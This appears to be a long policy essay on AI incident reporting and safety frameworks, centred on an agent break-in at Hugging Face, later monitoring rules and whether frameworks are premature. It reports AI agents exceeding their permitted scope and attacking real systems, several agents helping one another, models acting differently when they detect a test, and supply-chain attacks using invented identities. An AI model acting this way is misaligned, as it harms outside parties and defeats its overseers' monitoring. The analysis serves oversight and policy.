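| Rule | What developers report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
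| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports New York's deadline and a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators have since brought some of the act's key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

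The European category for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the July incident best, but it is unclear how much of a company's internal testing the EU rules cover. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released but only some internal uses. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage in July, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

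All these deadlines start when the company realizes it has an incident. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days and had recognized the problem in late May, its report would have been due in mid-June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started with the July alert, the report would have been due in early August. A shorter deadline would make little difference if the people who see the first signs don't pass them on.

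### How many incidents there have been

Nobody has a reliable count of AI incidents. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state will combine the reports and remove the names, and the public cannot request the originals. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

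The AI Incident Database, a voluntary database run by a nonprofit, lists more than 1,000 incidents, many involving deepfakes and scams. Its editors work largely from news stories, so an accident inside a company's test environment will be missing unless someone makes it public. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share this information privately, so outsiders can't count those reports either.

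The remaining figures come from companies and testers that chose to publish them. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Without the number of tests, readers can learn little from that figure about how often models misbehave, and nothing about which company's models are worse. Totals also depend on the unit counted. The July incident is one event, or about 700 if each agent that joined in is counted separately.

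Publishing helped other developers find problems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left them connected. An older model kept attacking after identifying its target as probably real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic might not have looked for these cases if OpenAI had kept quiet. United's 1974 warning could have helped TWA in the same way if United had shared it outside the company.

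Other incidents became public in different ways. Mission Local describes a May incident, involving a German website, that the public learned about from Reuters. KQED points out that other developers may have had such incidents even though they have not disclosed any.

### Who can investigate

An airline cannot decide whether the NTSB investigates a crash or what the investigators ask. No public body has the same independent role in investigating AI incidents. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI developers, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 does not require such audits.

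OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices. They published their findings on August 26 as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that, apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

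But OpenAI limited what they could examine. They covered only June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report therefore provides useful evidence about the agents but very little about the company. An equivalent report on Texas City would have described the tower and the faulty gauge but left out BP's budget cuts.

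METR has since called for fuller investigations. These would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents tried to deceive people, what in training caused the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes address those causes. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

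State officials can demand evidence that invited researchers cannot. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then issued a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). But an attorney general's job is to establish whether a company broke the law, not what other developers should do to prevent a repeat.

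### New requirements in a month

On August 18, 30 days after its alert, OpenAI set out its new requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had already stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

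The lasting changes concern isolation and monitoring:

- Code that a model writes has to run in a more strongly isolated environment.
- Breaking into one part of the system should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- Automated monitors have to watch all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, they have to watch every use with tools.
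- The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it looks like a serious breach, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, though this varies widely. The company later added clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules address the failure in May more directly than better isolation does.

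Older industries usually took years to get from an accident to a rule.

| Event | Rule that followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grover shoe factory explosion, 1905 | Detailed boiler rules in Massachusetts, 1908 | 3 years |
| Comet crashes, 1954 | British fatigue tests on complete cabins, 1956 | 2 years |
| Seveso release, 1976 | European directive on major hazards, 1982 | 6 years |
| Bhopal release, 1984 | OSHA's process safety standard, 1992 | 8 years |
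| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | OpenAI's new requirements, August 2026 | 1 month |

The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the older rules applied to whole industries, while OpenAI's apply only to OpenAI, which can change them whenever it likes. Companies in older industries could also act quickly on their own. After the first Comet crash of 1954, modified airplanes returned to service in about ten weeks, but the modifications did not address the real cause.

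It is also unclear how much of the change was a response to the incident. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's August 7 finding about Astra warranted stronger safeguards on its own, and it helped lead the company to start rewriting its framework.

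Changing the law takes longer. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The July incident suggests that the law's current definition of an incident is too narrow for that.

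### Whether the new requirements work

The main evidence so far is a test OpenAI ran on its own records. The company found that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the test mainly shows that they could catch a repeat of it. The test also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, but in May testing continued even though some staff saw the problem.

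OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked the systems around it while working on the same set of hacking tasks. Adding the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold, which suggests that simple precautions can help a lot. But testers sometimes deliberately leave safeguards off, as OpenAI did here, to find out how dangerous a model can be. During those tests, companies have to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

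Speed may also be a problem. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, which is about 700 an hour even if spread over a full day. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

A long period without another incident would be weak evidence of safety. If OpenAI ran 10,000 monitored tests and no agent escaped, the rule of three would exclude only escape rates above about 3 in 10,000. That calculation also assumes the runs are independent, but the agents in July were helping one another. The hazard may also be adversarial. OpenAI's governance framework treats a model's ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning as a sign of greater danger, so the company does not expect monitors that work on today's models to work on every later one.

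### Liability and candor

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident. He says the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

A suit like this could make developers less open. OpenAI published the missed warnings from May in its own account of the incident, less than 12 weeks before the state sued. Another company's lawyers might reasonably conclude it is safer to publish less, or to avoid putting such warnings in writing. It is too early to know whether any have.

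Aviation reduces this conflict by separating learning from punishment. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA rather than the FAA, and Congress has barred plaintiffs in damages suits from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence. California's SB 53 offers much less protection. It keeps incident reports out of public records, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, may share them with other agencies. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

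Still, the threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Malpractice costs did the same for anesthesiologists, and their insurers' closed claims later became evidence for better standards. OpenAI's candor also had limits, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI disclosed its part, and complete silence would have been risky.

The case for protecting reports is strongest for near misses, where nobody outside the company has been harmed or is likely to find out. The July incident had a victim, so even a reporting system modeled on aviation's would probably have left OpenAI open to a suit. People may also learn more from the suit, because a court can order OpenAI to produce evidence about the decisions that Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine.

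## Whether AI safety frameworks are premature

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could see what had gone wrong and write requirements to match. Most of the dangers in AI safety frameworks have not yet produced an event like that. The charge that developers wrote their frameworks too early rests on four premises:

1. Tests of AI models don't measure the dangers well enough for a rule to depend on them.
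2. Models change faster than anyone can learn from them.
3. Nobody can learn about the worst harms by trial and error.
4. Frameworks therefore give false assurance, and companies loosen them when they start to bind.

If all four are true, the frameworks are premature and not merely early.

### What the tests measure

A test is valid if its result predicts what a model would do, or help someone do, in real use. In biology, test results can predict this poorly. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Yet Anthropic could not tell from results like these whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Much laboratory work is what Rasmussen called skill-based, and written answers don't test it. On Bohn's scale,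 developers can measure a model's score repeatably, but they don't know how much more an attacker could do with a higher-scoring model.

Tests also become less useful once models pass nearly all of them, because they can no longer show whether the next model is more capable. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before.

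Tests of how a model tends to behave are even less reliable. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic concluded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause. It has since added tests for the same behavior, including a deliberately faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the permitted limits. These tests should help catch a repeat, but they have the same weakness as OpenAI's improved monitors because Anthropic designed them around failures it already knew about.

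A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Models do assess whether a situation is real. One of those Claude models, for example, judged that its target probably was.

Suppose a model recognizes a test with probability r and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, it will misbehave in only (1 − r) × m of tests. When r is 90 percent, a model that misbehaves in one in ten real tasks will misbehave in one in a hundred tests. The rule of three also becomes weaker, because the upper limit on the real rate after N tests without misbehavior is 3 / (N × (1 − r)). At the same r, 3,000 clean tests would rule out rates above 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Testers rarely know r, and more capable models will probably recognize tests more often.

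This is a serious problem for a rule that requires safeguards only after tests prove a model is dangerous. It matters less for a rule that requires them once tests can no longer show that a model is safe, which is how both OpenAI and Anthropic have acted in practice. Tests then only have to show that weak models are safe, and quick tests of biological knowledge could do this until models began to pass them. After that, every new model gets the safeguards, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models.

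Tests can rule out dangerous knowledge more reliably than misaligned behavior. A model that fails a biology test probably lacks the knowledge, unless it is deliberately underperforming, but a model may behave well in a test only because it has detected that it is being tested. The first premise is therefore much stronger for misaligned behavior than for dangerous knowledge.

### Eight months of hacking tests

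Hacking is the easiest of the dangers to test, but even those tests went out of date within months. In April 2026, AISI tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

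AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because the test network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI predicted that undefended networks would soon be too easy a test to distinguish between the best models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thought that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't prevent this just by not training models to hack. The Decoder also reported that in May a newer version of Mythos became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

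AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest was Zero Energy, a company network that had gone through a security design review and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), had no intentionally planted way in. On December 1 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken into it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

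| Month in 2026 | Simulated target | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | A newer Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs |

The count of 12 comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a network whose staff are watching for intruders, but it is still a large advance in eight months.

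Forecasters also underestimated the pace. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, which makes California's yearly review of frameworks slow by comparison.

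This pace is a strong argument against rules that name particular tests or numerical limits, but a weaker one against a rule that tells developers to test each new model with the best methods available. Testers can repeat a hacking test for every model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, found that the model solved 39 percent of the company's Hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, so the testers still had harder tasks in reserve.

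Testers have also quickly turned their own mistakes into procedure. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing by October 1.

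The remedies have changed more slowly than the attacks. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations could still stop most of these attacks by installing updates, controlling access and keeping good logs. Like the Philadelphia panel's strength test for boilers, these precautions work against many causes at once. Zero Energy makes them look less sufficient, because its builders had followed good practice and two models got in anyway. The NCSC responded to that result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes the risk as changed for every organization.

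### Harms that nobody can learn from by trial

Engineers learned about metal fatigue partly from the wreckage of crashed Comet airliners. Nobody can learn about engineered pandemics that way, and a disaster caused by a model that escapes human control might leave no chance to write a better rule.

Older industries also learned from smaller events and from experiments, and AI developers have plenty of both. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. Developers can respond by keeping credentials out of the models' reach, even without a theory of machine motives.

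Near misses are less useful for estimating how common a problem is. Anthropic found its three cases of unauthorized access among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. With only three cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, even if the runs were alike. In a follow-up letter, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test the total covered. Without those details, outsiders can't use the figure as a rate for any particular model or type of test.

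Simulations can supply cases much faster than any source aviation or anesthesia had. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated projects where it could attack the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on. It did so without permission in 29.2 percent of the simulations, in some cases inventing identities and inserting malicious code into open-source projects, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. AISI found that earlier OpenAI models did this less often. At Astra's rate, researchers would need about 34 simulations to collect ten cases.

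But the cases people collect this way are mostly frequent failures, and the third premise is about rare ones. Researchers can easily study a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in a third of simulations, but not one that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do serious damage. If the second model can recognize a simulation, its good behavior in many simulations is weak evidence of how it will behave outside them.

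For biological weapons, researchers can test parts of the chain separately, as anesthesiologists did with oximeters. They can measure how often classifiers block a dangerous request, and whether novices do better at harmless laboratory work with a model's help. They can't test the last part, in which someone with more ability decides to attack and succeeds. The third premise therefore holds for the complete chain, and no developer can validate an action rule against biological attack by measuring whether it reduces the number of attacks.

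An uneventful period doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI, a research group, describes skeptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But even if a disaster happened once every two years on average, 78 percent of six-month periods would pass without one.

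### False assurance and loosened promises

Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers gave false assurance for most of a year. The company introduced them in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its newest model was safe without them. Until April 2026, they did not run on 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and when it did, it retroactively gave the period a worse rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is points out.

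This false assurance came from too little procedure, not from immature science. The classifiers were a reasonable remedy, but apparently nobody checked that they were on everywhere. Army airmen wrote the B-17's checklists to catch this kind of slip. A routine action rule, such as a monthly check of every route to the model, would probably have ended the false assurance much sooner.

The gap is public because Anthropic disclosed it in one of the risk reports that its framework requires. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. He adds that this view depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst of it.

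The charge that companies loosen their frameworks is harder to answer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, examines the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and two narrower promises. It moved protection of model weights against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promised to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

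The promise to pause had always contained an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started Anthropic at a high standard that it could lower if others were careless, but under the new one it starts lower and adopts stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead.

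Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would break. They also accept that the old policy created a bad incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, its staff have a reason to find that it has not. Punishing pilots who report their mistakes creates a similar problem.

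The promise to pause is the part of the early frameworks that was most plausibly written down too early. It was an action rule, so its writers needed evidence that the action would work. They did not know whether one company's pause would make anyone safer while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic later argued that it would not. It is less certain that the promise did harm, because it may have distorted judgments about thresholds but nobody has shown that it changed one.

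A less charitable reading is that the promise was sound and Anthropic withdrew it as it became clear how hard it would be to keep. The dates fit both this reading and the one in which Anthropic had found a design flaw. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which earlier versions had tied to much stronger security.

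Williams and Freund argued that if one company cannot act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules modeled on the FAA's, under which the government would block the release of models that failed safety tests. In November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its framework did not require the delay. This is some evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never slow down, although six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy implied.

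Other companies may also treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own frameworks. Eleven had adopted similar ones by early 2026, many modeled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the weaker commitments but not the risk reports that came with them.

### What early rules can do

The best defense of the frameworks is that they contain few action rules about dangerous models. They mostly require a company to identify threats, test for them, argue that its safeguards are good enough, and have someone senior approve the argument. Developers can require a search for dangers before they know the right precautions, as chemical companies did when they adopted HAZOP, and they have at least the beginnings of a method for that search.

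A British chemical plant sends its safety report to a regulator that can judge it, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own, which Williams and Freund describe as grading their own homework. Many frameworks also leave drastic steps, such as pausing development, to the company's discretion, so even a well-informed reviewer has few criteria for checking a decision, and the steamboat law of 1838 failed in much the same way.

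Amodei's proposals would address part of this. They include legal requirements for risk assessment, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Downer's objection to copying aviation's rules without its flying hours applies here too, but evaluators with this access, like checklists, can be useful without a long operating record.

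Early rules can also make companies prepare. In October 2025, four months before Anthropic began its regular risk reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act against the company. The report described the exercise as practice for obligations that might come later. Anthropic had a second team review the report, and METR reviewed it independently. By the time the company had trouble ruling out that a model could do a junior researcher's job, its staff had already written one risk report and had outsiders criticize it.

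Some other developers now use similar classifiers against biological weapons, and Anthropic credits its framework for that too. It is hard to know how much would have happened without the framework. A company that sells to banks and governments has commercial reasons to prevent misuse, and most of the evidence that the framework changed priorities comes from the people who ran it.

Defenders add that rules improve through revision. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's changes partly for this reason, and warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. The US Navy constantly rewrote its flight manuals, and nobody concluded that the first editions were a mistake. But the Navy's revisions came from accidents and tests, and its pilots had to follow whatever edition was in force. AI developers have more freedom than those pilots if they can rewrite a rule before it restricts them,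 so the reason for each change matters more than the number of changes.

Waiting for better evidence would also risk harm that a safeguard could have prevented. Suppose a safeguard costs C and reduces the probability p of a harm worth H by a fraction e. On average, it pays for itself if p is greater than C / (e × H). For a $10 million safeguard that halves the chance of a $1 billion loss, the break-even probability is 2 percent. If the safeguard costs $100 million, it is 20 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows p for most of the dangers in the frameworks, but they show why developers can justify a cheap safeguard, such as logging what their agents do, on weak evidence, while they need a much stronger case for a long pause.

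Another criticism is that frameworks focus on developers when society might gain more by protecting the likely targets. This is persuasive for hacking. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, lagged the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. (That was before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.) The NCSC says cheap open models are one reason attacks have increased. If the gap is still about that size, one company's safeguards give everyone else a few months to repair their systems, and the benefit depends on how many they repair in that time. Making a population resistant to a new disease in a few months is much harder, so the case for controlling access to models is stronger for biological threats.

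### Sorting the hazards

The arguments lead to different conclusions for different hazards, so it helps to apply the four conditions to each one. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence described so far, not published findings, and experts could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Hazard | People can recognize it in time | They know a response that works | Few variants | Stable | Type of rule that fits |
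|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Mostly | Yes for ordinary criminals, no for the most capable states | Partly | Partly | Action rules, plus a goal rule for attacks by states |
| Known chemical and biological misuse | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Action rules for screening, process rules for finding ways around it |
| Cyberattack | Ability yes, misuse partly | Partly | No | No | Process rules for developers, action rules for defenders |
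| Misaligned behavior | Not reliably | Only to limit the damage | No | No | Action rules for isolation and monitoring, process rules for the rest |
| Automated AI research | Only late | No | Unclear | No | Process rules with outside review |

Theft of model weights is the AI hazard most like an ordinary industrial one. The weights are a very large file, and a company can cap how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. If the file is one terabyte and the cap is one megabyte per second, copying it out takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Like a locked cockpit door, the cap works whatever the intruder's motive, and it also works however the thief got in. It doesn't stop someone from training a rival model on the original model's answers, and it doesn't change RAND's judgment that nobody can yet keep out the most capable states. A company can set a goal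 of stopping those states, but it can't honestly list the steps that would achieve it.

Experts can list the known chemical and biological weapons, so developers can train classifiers to recognize requests about them and require that the classifiers run on every conversation. The wording people use to get past the classifiers changes, so developers need to keep searching for it, as Anthropic does with its bug bounties. Developers can't handle new weapons the same way, because experts can't list weapons that haven't been invented.

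Tests can measure a model's cyberattack ability well, but misuse is hard to recognize because defenders looking for flaws ask many of the same questions as attackers. Attack methods are numerous and change constantly, but a developer can still follow a process rule that requires new tests and a new decision for each model. Detailed rules about what to do are more useful to the organizations under attack, which have known for years that they should install updates promptly.

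People can limit the damage from misaligned behavior without knowing its cause, even though it is the hardest of these hazards to recognize. An agent with no route to the internet can't break into another company's systems, whether it is confused, cheating on a test or pursuing some aim of its own. This is why OpenAI could write exact rules on isolation and alerts within a month, although researchers still can't reliably explain why models behave this way.

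For automated research, the tests have saturated, benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened, and no one has tested a response. A rule written now that required a specific action would therefore be a guess. It would be more useful to require a company to measure the pace of its own research, show the figures to outsiders, and decide in advance who will act on them. A speed limit like the one Amodei proposes would require a specific action, so its writers would first need a better way to measure speed.

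The most serious objection to this table is that it treats the five hazards as separate. The action rules in the upper rows work only if software and people carry them out faithfully. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If a misaligned model helps write or run the software that limits outgoing data or screens conversations, protection against the best-understood hazard is only as good as protection against misalignment, the worst-understood one. New software undermined the runaway-stabilizer procedure on the 737 MAX in a similar way.

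The objection gets stronger as developers hand more work to their models, so a company should keep its most important controls simple enough for people to check by hand and should not let models change the controls that restrict them. The objection doesn't make the action rules premature, though, because a cap on outgoing data still stops most thieves today.
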